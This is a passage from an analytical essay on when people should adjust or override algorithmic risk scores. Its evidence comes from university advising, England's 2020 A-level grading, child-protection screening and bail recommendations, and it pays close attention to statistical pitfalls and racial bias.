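These five made up 5,615 of the 8,385 interventions in the data, or 67%. Schechtman and colleagues conclude that the advisers plausibly used expertise to target about two-thirds of their interventions.

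The 67% is the share of interventions that belong to a type with a detectable link to outcomes, but advisers may not have used hidden knowledge each time. The timetable category could pass the test even if they used it for only one timetable in ten. Advisers recommended a timetable to most students by default, so any expertise there must lie in what the timetable contained. The true share could also be higher than 67%, because the test has little power to detect a link for rare types of intervention.

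The statistical evidence is also weak. After correction for the number of tests, the five p-values ranged from 0.040 to 0.050, just within the usual threshold for significance. In a slightly different version of the test, the result for timetable corrections was no longer significant. No intervention in a student's first year was significantly linked to enrollment or graduation four years later, though an effect may be hard to detect after so long.

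### Hidden knowledge or newer grades?

A bigger problem is that the researchers did not count the grades students had earned since arriving as recorded data. They matched students on facts from enrolment, such as school grades, test scores and family finances, and compared them only within the same term.

Two students may have identical enrolment data, but one fails two courses in the autumn. In the spring her adviser sees the grades and warns her about her progress, and she does badly again. The test treats the warning as something the records can't explain, so the adviser appears to have hidden knowledge. But an up-to-date alert system would have had the same grades, and the adviser may even have been responding to an alert.

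The researchers did not have access to the advisers' risk ratings, which might have settled this. The results therefore concern what advisers knew beyond the enrolment data, but don't show what they knew beyond the score on their screens, which is the knowledge that could justify an adjustment.

Schechtman and colleagues read 1,594 of the advisers' comments and counted the reasons advisers gave for the interventions that passed the test. They found 166 reasons for telling a student to make an appointment. Of these, 109 were low engagement, usually a missed appointment or a failure to book one, and another 12 were that the student had not registered for classes. Only five were personal circumstances, such as losing a stable place to live. A university could easily record engagement and registration and add them to its score, as Dawes and colleagues would recommend.

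Other comments describe knowledge that would be harder to put in a database. One student was uncomfortable in a maths course and wanted to take it in the summer instead. The adviser agreed, partly because the student had already completed two summer courses. Another student wanted a break from maths but needed more credits that autumn, so the adviser pressed them to take the course. Both wanted to postpone maths, but a rule allowing this would have been wrong for one of them. The comments show careful reasoning, but they don't show that the advice worked, because nobody knows how the students would have fared with the opposite advice.

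Some of the links probably have nothing to do with the advisers' skill. Students who ask about next term's timetable usually plan to return, so they would be more likely to enrol than other students even if the advice were useless. Schechtman and colleagues found such requests in the comments and acknowledge that they could explain part of the result for recommended timetables.

### The same programme at 11 universities

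A randomised trial gives much better evidence about whether the programme helped students. *MAAPS Advising Experiment* (Rossman, Kurzweil and Lewis, 2023) reports a trial at 11 large public universities, including Georgia State. A lottery assigned 10,946 students either to the programme plus their university's usual advising or to the usual advising alone.

After six years, 70% of the students in each group had graduated, from their original university or another. The share who had graduated or were still enrolled was 76% with the programme and 77% without it. Arnold Ventures, a foundation that helped fund the trial, reviewed it and considered it well conducted, with only 4% of students missing from the final analysis. A trial of this size would very probably have detected an average gain of three percentage points in the graduation rate.

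At Georgia State, however, 68% of students in the programme graduated, compared with 61% of the others. The evaluators treated results for single universities as secondary, with good reason. If the programme had no effect anywhere, there would still be about an 18% chance that at least one of the 11 universities would show a difference as extreme as Georgia State's (p = 0.018), in either direction. With 964 students in the analysis, the seven-point gain also has a margin of error of about six points either way.

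The trial also produced a discouraging result at the University of California, Riverside, where students in the programme were five percentage points less likely to have graduated or still be enrolled. Rossman and colleagues attribute this mainly to the last term, when 20 students in the programme were still enrolled without a degree, compared with 38 in the other group. Such small numbers are weak evidence that the advisers drove students away, and Georgia State's gain deserves some of the same scepticism.

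There are better reasons to expect a real effect at Georgia State, though. The university had developed the programme, and *Findings from MAAPS*, a summary by the trial's evaluator, Ithaka S+R, notes that it already had the data tools and advising system to support it. Georgia State also continued for six years, while the other universities stopped after three. Schechtman and colleagues report that by the fourth year, its students in the programme had earned six more credits on average and had grade averages 0.16 points higher.

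The other universities often failed to provide the programme as planned. Eight of them gave students a new adviser in addition to their existing one, which confused students and annoyed some of the existing advisers. A few had no working alert system for the first half of the programme. Six lost advisers or other staff within two years, so caseloads grew. At four universities, between a third and a half of the students in the programme had not met their new adviser in person by the end of the second year, so the new advisers had little private information about those students to use.

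Even at Georgia State, the trial can't show that the advisers' judgement produced the gain. Students in the programme had advisers with smaller caseloads, regular reviews of their degree plans and more active outreach, and any of these could have helped. Georgia State's advisers did not contact students more often than advisers elsewhere did. To isolate the value of judgement, a university would have to give two groups of students the same alerts and the same amount of adviser time, but let advisers choose the help in only one group.

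The Georgia State results by race are also inconclusive. The graduation rate for Black students was 70% in the programme and 55% outside it, while for other students it was 69% and 68%. Rossman and colleagues suggest that Black students may have benefited more because they had more contact with advisers. But Black students in the programme averaged 23.3 interactions over four years, against 21.2 for other students in it. That difference of about 10% seems too small to explain a gain of 15 percentage points for one group and 1 for the other, unless the extra interactions came at critical moments.

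Students seem to have valued the MAAPS programme. In surveys across the 11 universities, those with a MAAPS adviser were more satisfied with their advising and felt they better understood how their university worked. Only about 8% of students answered the last survey, so the results may not represent the rest. This more satisfied group was not more likely to graduate overall, so a college shouldn't judge its advisers by satisfaction alone.

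### What a dropout score leaves out

Schools can also gain little from a fairly accurate warning. Perdomo and colleagues, who showed that the high-risk label in Wisconsin's early-warning system was informative, also estimated how the risk scores affected students. They compared students just above and just below a cut-off, as LaForest did for parole. According to Schechtman and colleagues, the effects were small, and missing data on what schools did next made it hard to explain why. Schools may have ignored the labels, or they may have offered help that didn't work.

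A more accurate score might not solve the second problem. Here are three invented students, each with a true 40% risk of dropping out without help, and each one's risk with different kinds of help.

| Student's difficulty | No help | Emergency grant | Tutoring | Compact timetable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owes the college money | 40% | 15% | 40% | 40% |
| Is failing maths | 40% | 38% | 20% | 38% |
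| Cannot walk far | 40% | 40% | 35% | 25% |

A perfect dropout score gives all three students the same number, because it estimates only the risk in the "no help" column. If the college offered everyone the same kind of help, the best choice would be the grant, which would reduce the average risk to 31%. An adviser who found out each student's problem and matched the help to it would reduce the average to 20%, even though she forecast no student's risk better than the score did.

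Schechtman and colleagues cite a formal version of this argument, *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) by Liu, Barocas, Kleinberg and Levy. It shows that accurately predicting an outcome is not enough to choose an effective intervention for an individual.

Advisers can also choose the wrong help, because they don't have a table like the one above. They have to estimate its entries from experience, and each student reveals at most one entry, because the student either receives tutoring or doesn't. An adviser who thinks tutoring usually works may be remembering motivated students who would have passed anyway. A long conversation can make her confident that she has found the cause of a problem, but she may still be wrong about the remedy. There is good reason to involve an adviser, since a risk score can't be used to choose the help, but that doesn't show that she chooses well.

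When a risk score predicts whether students will leave a university, a successful transfer can count as a dropout. One Georgia State student had a conditional offer from Georgia Tech and wanted to earn enough credits to transfer. The adviser warned the student that some computing courses would not count there. If the student transferred successfully, the transfer would count as a dropout from Georgia State, even though the advice had helped. The trial's evaluators avoided this mistake by counting degrees from any university. An adviser who lowered such a student's high score because the student was doing well would make the forecast less accurate, since the student is very likely to leave.

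### When help makes a correct warning look false

Effective help can make an accurate dropout prediction look wrong, just as effective supervision would for a probation officer's forecast. Suppose 100 students are correctly scored as having a 40% risk of dropping out without help. If the college helps them all and only 25 leave, the score will seem 15 points too high.

The mistake can feed back into the score. If the college uses these outcomes to update its model, next year's students with the same records will get a score of 25%. The new scores will reflect the risk for students who receive help, but the college will use them to decide who needs it. If it helps only students above 30%, it will stop helping this group, and their dropout rate will return to 40%.

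An adviser's good work can also look harmful. Take 200 students with a score of 40%, and suppose that 50 of them have a true risk of 70% because of problems that nobody has recorded, while the other 150 have a risk of 30%. A skilled adviser identifies exactly the 50 at high risk and helps them, which reduces their risk from 70% to 50%. The college's data then look like this:

| | Students | Number who leave | Share who leave |
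|---|---|---|---|
| Received help | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| Received no help | 150 | 45 | 30% |

The adviser's help lowered the risk of dropping out by 20 points. A naive comparison would suggest that it raised the risk by 20, because the students who met her left far more often than the others, even though all had the same score.

This may explain why three of the five interventions that passed the test at Georgia State were linked with lower grades. Schechtman and colleagues favour this explanation, and the comments support it, since advisers often told students to make an appointment because they had stopped turning up. But some of the advice may have done harm, and the logs aren't enough to rule that out. A positive link doesn't prove that an intervention helped either, as in the case of the students who asked about next term's timetable.

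The Dutch forecasts have a milder version of the same problem. The teachers who predicted dropout taught those students and were supposed to keep them on the programme. If a teacher noticed a student in difficulty, forecast that he would leave and then persuaded him to stay, the researchers counted the forecast as an error. They also considered whether teachers might cause the dropouts they predicted, but thought it unlikely because teachers had nothing to gain from losing students.

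### One student's case, from score to decision

This case is invented, but it uses the kinds of facts that appear in the Georgia State comments. A college offers tutoring to students whose risk of dropping out is above 50%, and an adviser has one place left. A first-year student comes to see her in week seven. The student's score is 40%, and it includes her attendance up to last week but no grades from this term.

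The adviser first checks what the score already includes. The student has missed a lot of maths classes, but those absences are part of the reason her score is as high as 40%, so raising the forecast because of them would count them twice. The student also says she is determined to stay. Students who later leave often say the same, so the adviser does not change the forecast for that either.

Then the student mentions that she failed her maths midterm on Monday. The score can't include this yet. The adviser knows from past records that, among students with the same score, those who leave are twice as likely to have failed a midterm as those who stay. The student's odds of leaving therefore rise from 2:3 to 4:3, which is a risk of 57%.

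The adviser asks the student why she has been missing maths. She says she has a condition that makes walking slow and painful, and the class starts ten minutes after another of her classes ends on the far side of campus. This explains the absences and probably the failed midterm. The adviser has no good evidence that students with this explanation drop out more or less often than others with the same absences and grade, so she keeps the forecast at 57%. But she now knows that moving the student to a maths class in a nearby building might help a great deal.

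The college's rule would give this student the tutoring place, since 57% is above 50%. The adviser also has another student in mind, with a risk of 45%, who attends every class but can't follow the algebra. She estimates how each would do:

| | No help | New timetable | Tutoring | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student who cannot walk far | 57% | 40% | 52% | 36% |
| Student who cannot follow the algebra | 45% | 45% | 25% | 25% |

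The timetable change costs nothing, so the first student will get it in any case. If she also gets the tutoring, as the rule recommends, her dropout risk is 36% and the other student's is 45%. If the other student gets the tutoring, as the adviser suggests, the risks are 40% and 25%. In 100 such pairs, the rule would lead to 81 dropouts and the adviser's alternative to 65.

She therefore gives the tutoring place to the student with the lower risk. She adjusted one forecast because the score did not yet include a grade, and she overrode the college's rule because she thinks another action would help more. Before the new timetable starts, she writes down the 57%, the expected 40%, and the reason for each.

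The adjustment is better supported by evidence than the override. The college could count how many past leavers and stayers had failed midterms, but the adviser had to guess the effects of tutoring and the new timetable. If tutoring reduced the second student's risk only to 43%, the rule's choice would be slightly better, with 81 dropouts per 100 pairs compared with 83 under the override.

The adviser will learn almost nothing from whether the student stays, because a student can easily stay at a 57% risk or leave at a 40% risk. Even 100 similar cases could mislead her. If she raised 100 forecasts from 40% to 57%, arranged new timetables and then saw 40 students leave, the result would match her expectations. It would also match the original scores if the new timetables had made no difference. To tell which explanation was right, the college would need outcomes for similar students who had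 also failed the midterm but kept their old timetables.

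## Scores that repeat historical patterns, and whether people correct them

The adviser in the invented case corrected a score that lacked one student's latest grade. Other errors push a whole group's scores in the same direction because the model learned from past treatment, records or conditions. This historical-pattern bias has at least four sources, and someone who knows the student can spot some of them much more easily than others.

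### How the past gets into a score

The recorded outcome may be a poor measure of the one that matters. Suppose a student leaves a two-year electrical course after one year because a firm has hired her as an apprentice. The college records her as a dropout, and its model then gives high risk scores to students like her. An adviser can easily find out about such a job and see that nothing has gone wrong. But if he lowers the next such student's score, it becomes a worse forecast of what the college will record. It would be more sensible to stop counting these students as dropouts.

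An institution's past treatment of people may have produced the outcome that a score predicts. For years, another college refused to enrol students for a new term if they owed it money, and many never came back. A student who owes $200 now has a risk score of 60%. If the college still enforces the rule, that forecast may be accurate, but it reflects the rule more than anything about her. An adviser who knows the rule can ask the college to waive the debt, though he can't observe how many of the earlier students would have stayed without it. The problem is more direct when a model learns from past decisions, as in the admissions trial, where a high score meant only that an applicant resembled people the university used to accept.

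A group's record may also be a poor guide to one of its members. For example, most students from a certain school might fail first-year physics because the school has no specialist maths teacher, so every student from there gets a high risk score. One of them taught himself the missing maths over the summer, and his tutor can see this from his homework within a few weeks. The score may be perfectly calibrated for students from that school and still be far too high for him.

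Finally, conditions may have changed. Half the students from one town used to drop out because the last bus left before evening classes ended. A later bus started running in September. An adviser could know about it on its first day, but the model won't reflect the change until new students have finished the course.

Only the physics student's score is wrong because of something specific to him. The new bus, the debt rule and the definition of a dropout affect many students at once, so an adviser who notices them has learned something about the college or the town. Advisers can also repeat old patterns. A tutor who has spent 20 years watching students from one school fail physics may expect the next student from that school to fail before seeing any of his work.

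### Race in models of student success

Some universities use race as an input to their risk scores. In *Major Universities Are Using Race as a "High Impact Predictor" of Student Success* (2021), The Markup reported that software at the University of Massachusetts Amherst labelled Black men high-risk 3.9 times as often as white men, and Black women 2.8 times as often as white women. The Markup later reported that Wisconsin's early-warning system had a false-alarm rate 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for white students.

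Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2024), in *Inside the Black Box*, found a similar pattern in national data. They trained several models to predict whether students would earn a bachelor's degree within eight years of high school, then compared the models' errors by race.

| | Graduates whom the models expected to fail | Non-graduates whom the models expected to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Black students | 19% | 33% |
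| Hispanic students | 21% | 28% |
| White students | 12% | 65% |
| Asian students | 6% | 73% |

The models underestimated the chances of success for Black and Hispanic students who succeeded and overestimated them for white and Asian students who did not. However, the table doesn't show that an adviser should lower a Black student's risk score.

Suppose two groups have 100 students each, every student's predicted risk of dropping out is either 70% or 20%, and these scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups. In the first group, 60 students score 70% and 40 score 20%, so 50 drop out. In the second, 10 score 70% and 90 score 20%, so 25 drop out. If the college flags everyone who scores 70%, it wrongly flags 18 of the 50 students who stay in the first group (36%), but only 3 of the 75 who stay in the second (4%). It misses 16% of the students who drop out in the first group and 72% in the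 second. The error rates differ greatly between the groups, but changing any student's score would make the forecasts worse.

The difference in error rates still matters to students whom a college wrongly marks as likely to fail. But to decide whether a Black student's risk score of 40% is too high or too low, an adviser needs to know what share of Black students with that score drop out.

Bird, Castleman and Song (2024) made this comparison in *Are Algorithms Biased in Education?*, using records from Virginia's community colleges. They built one model to predict course completion and another to predict degree completion. Black students were less likely to succeed than white students with the same score, so both models underestimated their risk. If the colleges had used either model to allocate extra support, some Black students near the cut-off would not have received it. An adviser who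 had read about false alarms and lowered Black students' risk scores would have excluded even more of them.

The size of the error also depended on the model and the cut-off. In the degree model, it was more than five times as large among the tenth of students with the worst prospects as among the bottom half. In the course model, the pattern was reversed. An adviser would be unlikely to guess this from meeting students. Bird, Castleman and Song attribute the error partly to college records that predict Black students' success less well, especially for new students, and suggest collecting better data. An adviser may well know useful facts about a new student, but she can't tell from race alone which way to move the score.

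Correcting the model can also be hard. Gándara and colleagues found that common statistical methods for reducing bias generally failed to remove the differences between groups. In Wisconsin, Perdomo and colleagues questioned whether individual scores were needed, arguing that dropout is so concentrated in certain places that choosing students by school and district would direct help about as efficiently. That approach uses a school's poor record as a reason to help the school rather than as a fact about each of its students.

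### England's A-level grades in 2020

A-levels are the exams that most English students take at 18 to get into university. When the government cancelled them in 2020 because of the pandemic, the exams regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers at each school to estimate the grade each student would have achieved in each subject, and to rank the students in that subject from strongest to weakest.

For larger classes, Ofqual's algorithm used the ranking but ignored the teachers' grades. It first calculated the share of the class that should get each grade:

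P = C + r × (q − p).

C is the share of the school's students who got that grade in the subject over the previous three years. Based on students' exam results at 16, q is the share expected to get it this year, and p is the share expected to have got it in those earlier years. r is the proportion of the class with such results on record. Suppose 10% of a school's maths students got an A*, the top grade, over the previous three years, and the expected shares are 12% for this year's class and 10% for the earlier ones. If r is 1, then 12% of this year's class should get an A*. In a class of 25, that is the top three students in the teachers' ranking.

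At a school where nobody had achieved an A* in three years, C is zero. If this year's class had earlier results similar to those of previous classes, P is also zero, and even an outstanding student couldn't get an A*. Her teachers could rank her first, but the ranking couldn't show how far ahead of the others she was, so the calculation left out their most useful knowledge about her.

When students received their results on 13 August, about 39% of grades were lower than the teachers' estimates. The algorithm particularly disadvantaged strong students at schools with weak records. It also favoured small classes, because Ofqual thought their past results were too unreliable and gave some or all of the weight to the teachers' estimates. Small classes are more common at private schools. The share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools, compared with 2.0 points at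 comprehensives, the main type of state school.

Compared with the teachers' estimates, the algorithm cut the share of grades at C or above by 10.4 percentage points for the poorest students and 8.3 for the richest. The poorest students' teachers may have been more generous in their estimates, so the larger cut isn't clear evidence of bias against those students.

After four days of protests, the government let students keep whichever grade was higher. The share of A and A* grades, which had been about 25% in 2019 and about 28% under the algorithm, rose to about 38%. Many students got into universities that had just rejected them, but the grades were no longer comparable with those from earlier years.

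It is impossible to say with confidence whether the teachers' grades were more accurate, because nobody took the exams. In Ofqual's tests on the 2019 results, the algorithm gave roughly 60% of students the grade they had achieved. The tests overstated its accuracy, since they ranked students by their real exam marks instead of their teachers' opinions. Teachers had a poor record too. Wyness (2016), in *Predicted Grades*, found that only 16% of university applicants achieved the total their teachers had predicted for their best three A-levels, and 75% did worse. The 60% and 16% figures are closer than they look, because a method that gets each grade right 60% of the time, with independent errors, will get all three right only about 22% of the time.

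Ofqual later found no evidence that either the algorithm's grades or the final ones were systematically biased against poorer students or ethnic minorities. It compared the gaps between groups with those in previous years, so the finding means that neither method made the old gaps much worse. Letting teachers decide may not have helped every outstanding student at a weak school. Wyness found that teachers made slightly less generous predictions for high achievers from low-income families than for other high achievers.

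### A wrong score at a child-protection hotline

The teachers' grades replaced all the algorithm's grades that were lower. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-protection hotline staff had to decide case by case whether to trust a score when choosing which reports of neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores each report from 1 to 20. The first version scored the chance that someone would report the child again and the chance that the child would enter foster care, and showed staff the higher score. If the foster-care score was 18 or more, staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation.

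For about the first year and a half, a software fault set some of the score's inputs to zero, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault to test whether people can tell when a score is wrong. They found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones.

In a fuller version of the study, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova compared reports that should have had the same score. When the tool had shown too low a score, the odds that staff investigated were about 1.7 times as high as when it had shown the right one. These investigations were also more likely to find a family in need, and the odds that the county offered services or reopened an old case were about 2.8 times as high. Staff had apparently noticed risks that the displayed score understated.

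Staff may have been less able to resist a false alarm. In 41 cases, they were wrongly told, because of the fault, that they needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. They investigated these reports more often than similar ones, and the investigations seemed less likely to lead to services, but 41 cases are too few to be sure.

The fault didn't occur at random, so the under-scored families may have differed in ways that were obvious over the phone. Most of the errors were also small. More importantly, staff could still look up the correct records, so a worker who saw a low score and then read about three earlier investigations had good reason to distrust the score.

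Workers can't detect historical bias by checking a score against the records if the records contain the same bias. If officials used to investigate poor families more readily than rich ones, both the records and the score reflect the extra investigations, so the two will agree. The Allegheny study is good evidence that people can catch a miscalculation when they have the underlying facts, but much weaker evidence that they can correct facts produced by past bias.

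### Did a smaller racial gap mean better decisions?

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared the decisions of Allegheny's staff with a rule based on the tool's score alone, under which the county would investigate every child with a score of 15 or more. Under that rule, the county would have investigated 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The gap in the staff's actual decisions was 9 points.

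The county then sent the researchers corrected data. In their *Extended Analysis*, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) got the following results.

| Share of children investigated | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

With the tool, staff treated Black and white children much as they had before. The gap they "reduced" would have arisen only if the county had let the tool decide, which it never planned to do. Following the tool alone would also have meant investigating about 59% of these children, whereas staff investigated 47%, so the comparison partly reflects that higher rate. The rate doesn't explain the whole difference, though. When Fogliato and colleagues held it constant, following the tool alone would have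 led to investigations of 66% of reports involving Black children and 51% of the others, whereas staff with the tool investigated 62% and 53%.

Most of the staff described the narrower gap as an unintended side effect of considering each report in context, according to a summary by GroupLens (2022), a research lab at the University of Minnesota. They often used a parent's records to work out what was happening in the family, rather than counting every entry against the parent. One worker looked at criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse, and dismissed a prison term from ten years earlier as irrelevant to the current report.

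The smaller gap may reflect good judgement about old records, but it doesn't prove it. If staff had followed the tool for 40% of children and tossed a coin for the rest, they would have investigated about 57% of Black children and 50% of white children. That is also a gap of about 7 points, though a coin toss uses no information about the families. Any decisions that ignore the score, good or bad, will tend to shrink a gap that comes from the score.

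The accuracy figures are inconclusive. In the original analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and the staff for 46.5%. With the corrected data, the tool was right for 48.4% and the staff for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw any conclusion about which was more accurate.

Even with perfect data, it would be hard to say whether the tool or the workers were more accurate. The researchers counted an investigation as right if the child later entered foster care or someone soon reported the family again. But an investigation can itself lead to foster care, and a family that nobody visits may be more likely to be reported again. Officials and courts also decide which children enter foster care. If they removed Black children too readily in the past, a tool that predicts removal will look accurate when it repeats that pattern, and a worker who resists it will look wrong.

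There are some signs that staff did not choose which reports to investigate at random. Fogliato and colleagues report that the share of investigations that led to services rose from 14% before the tool to 17% afterwards, and the share that reopened an old case rose from 11% to 16%. The tool may have contributed to these increases, since staff investigated more of the highest-scoring reports and fewer of the others once they had it.

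Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, argue that the tool reduced racial disparities in staff decisions. They studied nearly 80,000 reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool was introduced, staff were about 6 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a white child with the same score. Afterward, this gap narrowed by about 3 percentage points, mainly among the highest-risk reports, where investigation became the default.

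The rates of needless investigations and of missed cases fell for both Black and white children. This is better evidence than a smaller gap alone, though the study again relied on removals to decide which cases staff had missed. Fogliato and colleagues found no change in the gap, but their data ended in 2017 and covered a shorter period before the tool was introduced. Two of the three researchers in the later study had helped build the tool.

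*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial in a large Colorado county that used a lottery to decide whether teams of social workers could see a similar score when they chose which families to investigate. The trial covered 4,681 children and measured harm with statewide hospital records, which avoids the problem of judging officials by their own decisions. Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A broader index of harm also fell slightly, by 0.05 standard deviations, but this result was barely significant at the usual threshold.

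The teams achieved this without investigating more families overall or more of the children with high scores. The score reflected a family's past contact with the agency but not the new allegation, which the team had just heard. The teams' notes suggest that the score led them to talk more about what had changed in the family. They seem to have used it to understand the new report, much as workers in Allegheny said they used old records.

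Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with the score did better than the score would have done alone, but no group in the trial made decisions by the score alone. The evidence on race is also limited, because only about 4% of the children were Black. Teams that saw the score investigated fewer of the Black children with low scores, with no clear increase in harm. This suggests that teams had previously investigated some of those families needlessly, although the sample is too small to rule out a slight increase in harm. This result, from teams given both the score and facts it left out, is the best evidence here that decisions can improve while the racial gap narrows.

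### When overrides widen the gap

In Kentucky, judges' use of discretion had the opposite effect on racial disparities. Judges already received a risk prediction for each defendant. In June 2011, a new law began recommending no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk, though judges could override the recommendation. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared low- and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk ones, for whom the law made no such recommendation.

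Before the change, judges spared about 30% of both Black and white defendants from money bail. The recommendation raised that share by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but only 9.4 for Black defendants. The difference remained when Albright compared people with identical scores. Judges overrode the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants, which created a gap that had hardly existed before.

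Most of the racial difference came from differences between judges. About three-quarters of it disappeared when Albright accounted for how each judge responded to the recommendation. Judges who saw more Black defendants were less inclined to follow the recommendation for anyone.

In a simple example, one judge sees 50 Black and 950 white defendants and spares 60% of each group from money bail. Another sees 400 Black and 600 white defendants and spares 40% of each. Although each judge treats the two groups the same, together they spare 42% of Black defendants and 52% of white defendants. Neither judge could detect this gap from the cases in their own court.

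The study doesn't show how many overrides were mistakes, because it covers judges' decisions but not what defendants did afterward. Albright suggests that elected judges in more racially mixed counties may feel that a recommendation gives them less protection from political criticism. A revised version with the same title, Albright (2025), focuses on the general effect of recommendations and estimates that they raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases.

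People can also respond to the same score differently depending on the defendant's race. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen asked people online to forecast whether real defendants would miss court or be arrested again before trial, and showed some of them a risk score. The score led participants to raise their forecasts more for Black defendants and lower them more for white ones. Their forecasts were also less accurate than the score, and they couldn't tell how accurate they or the score had been. The participants were not judges, and they knew only what a short profile gave them: each defendant's age, race, gender, alleged offence and criminal history. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about judges who have learned something more about a defendant. It shows that people can add bias to a score when they use it, as the weaker judges in the bail study by Angelova,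 Dobbie and Yang may have done by giving more weight to race.

The social workers in Colorado had just heard an allegation that the score didn't include, and they had to agree on a decision as a team. Kentucky's judges acted alone, and they received a recommendation under the law that some followed and others largely ignored. These differences may explain the results better than any general tendency to correct bias or add to it, but no study has varied them separately.

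### Correcting one case or correcting the score

An adviser who sees students one at a time will struggle even to notice an error that affects a whole group. Suppose a college's model gives 600 students from one group a 40% risk of leaving, when their true risk is 50%. One adviser has 15 of them. Based on the score, she would expect six to leave, but on average seven or eight will. Even if the score were right, eight or more would leave about one year in five, so she can't conclude much from losing eight. Across the college, about 300 of the 600 leave instead of the expected 240, a difference that would almost never occur by chance.

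If she does suspect the error and corrects it for her own students, she helps 15 of the 600. The other 585 still have scores that are 10 points too low. When tutoring places are scarce, her students may take places from others in the same group whose advisers haven't noticed the error. And if some advisers correct by 5 points and others by 20, students with the same risk will get different treatment, as defendants did in Kentucky. Raising the score to 50% for the whole group requires only a count of past outcomes and permission to use group membership in the calculation, so it doesn't depend on insight into individual students.

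If the recorded outcome is the problem, someone has to change what the model predicts. The best-known example is a score that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, which Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) examined in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*. The score predicted how much a patient's treatment would cost, as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Because the health care system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, Black patients received lower scores.

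Doctors could consider other facts before they enrolled anyone, but they corrected only a small part of the bias, much less than a model with a better target would have. When the researchers changed the target to a combination of cost and health, the bias fell by 84%. According to Albright, the company behind the score replied that it was only one of many things doctors were supposed to consider. Kentucky's experience makes that a weak defence, because a recommendation can change decisions considerably even when people are free to ignore it.

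Correcting the model is also risky, because any mistake then affects everyone. Ofqual tried to prevent one general error, teachers' optimism, but its method gave strong students at weak schools grades that no teacher could correct. A new target or a recalibration also cannot help the student who taught himself maths. No column in the data distinguishes him from his classmates, so the right remedy in his case is his tutor's adjustment.

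The strongest argument for correcting individual cases in the meantime is that repairs take time. The fault in Allegheny's software lasted about a year and a half. During that time, staff investigated many families whose scores were too low, and some of those families needed help. If the county had required staff to follow the scores until someone fixed the fault, more children in those families would have gone without a visit. A student whose college is still collecting better data needs a decision this term, and improving the model later won't restore a tutoring place she has lost.

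This argument is strongest when the person adjusting the score can say what has gone wrong and whether it makes the score too high or too low. The adviser who knows about the new bus can reasonably lower a student's score on the day it starts running. If she knows only that scores are often biased, she can't tell whether 40% is too high or too low, and the Virginia colleges show how easily she could guess wrong. The bus also serves every other student in the town, including those whose advisers don't know about it, so she should also tell the people who maintain the model.

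## Rules for making and checking adjustments

US federal probation officers must justify a discretionary override in writing and get a supervisor's approval, but the audit by Cohen and colleagues found that these overrides made risk levels less accurate. The overrides might have reduced accuracy even more without these requirements, but the audit couldn't test this because all the officers worked under them. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) lists written reasons and supervisors' approval among the safeguards that researchers still need to evaluate.

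A supervisor usually hears about a case only from the officer, so she can't easily tell whether the officer has judged the person correctly. She can check whether the tool already counts the fact the officer cites, but the federal supervisors approved many overrides based on facts it already counted. Requiring approval also takes time and may discourage good overrides as well as bad ones. If only one kind of override needs approval, decisions will tend to shift the other way, as they did in Allegheny County when the software fault wrongly made staff seek approval to skip an investigation.

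### Naming the fact and estimating first

An easier check is for the adviser to name the fact behind an adjustment and look for it in a list of the score's inputs. This would catch a fact that the score already includes, but not a general impression based largely on one. A stricter test, based on the framework of Alur and colleagues, is whether the fact helps predict who will leave among students whom the algorithm can't tell apart. For common facts, a college can check this by counting how many of these students left, with and without the fact. For a rare fact, the adviser has to explain why it should change the outcome so much.

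A college could also have advisers record their own estimate before they see the score. Green cites experiments in which asking people for a preliminary decision improved their use of an algorithm. But seeing the score first can also help. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict students' percentile ranks on a maths test. Participants and a statistical model used the same nine facts about each student. People who forecast without seeing the model's prediction differed from it by 18.7 percentiles on average. Those who saw it first and could use it freely differed from it by 8.2 and made smaller errors.

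These participants had no private information, so moving towards the model helped them. But the same tendency could lead an adviser who knows a decisive fact to change the score too little. Even so, a first estimate is useful for later checks because the score has not influenced it.

### Limits on size and number

People may refuse to use a model if they can't change its forecasts. In the first experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants earned more for accurate forecasts and knew that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model's forecasts over their own when they couldn't change them. The share rose to 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

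The size of the limit on adjustments hardly affected how many people chose the model. In a second experiment, with 816 people online, 71% chose the model when they could adjust its output by up to 10 percentiles, 71% when the limit was 5 and 68% when it was 2. When they couldn't adjust it at all, 47% chose it.

Allowing small adjustments helped by getting people to use a model that forecast better than they did, but the adjustments themselves did not make the model more accurate. A third experiment randomly assigned people to use the model unchanged, adjust it by up to 10 percentiles, or adjust it freely. In the first round, free adjustment produced significantly larger errors than the unchanged model, while capped adjustment did about as well as the model. In a second round, when participants could choose among several methods, the average error was 17.9 percentiles for those who chose capped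 adjustment, 18.2 for the model alone, 20.3 for free adjustment and 24.5 for their own forecasts.

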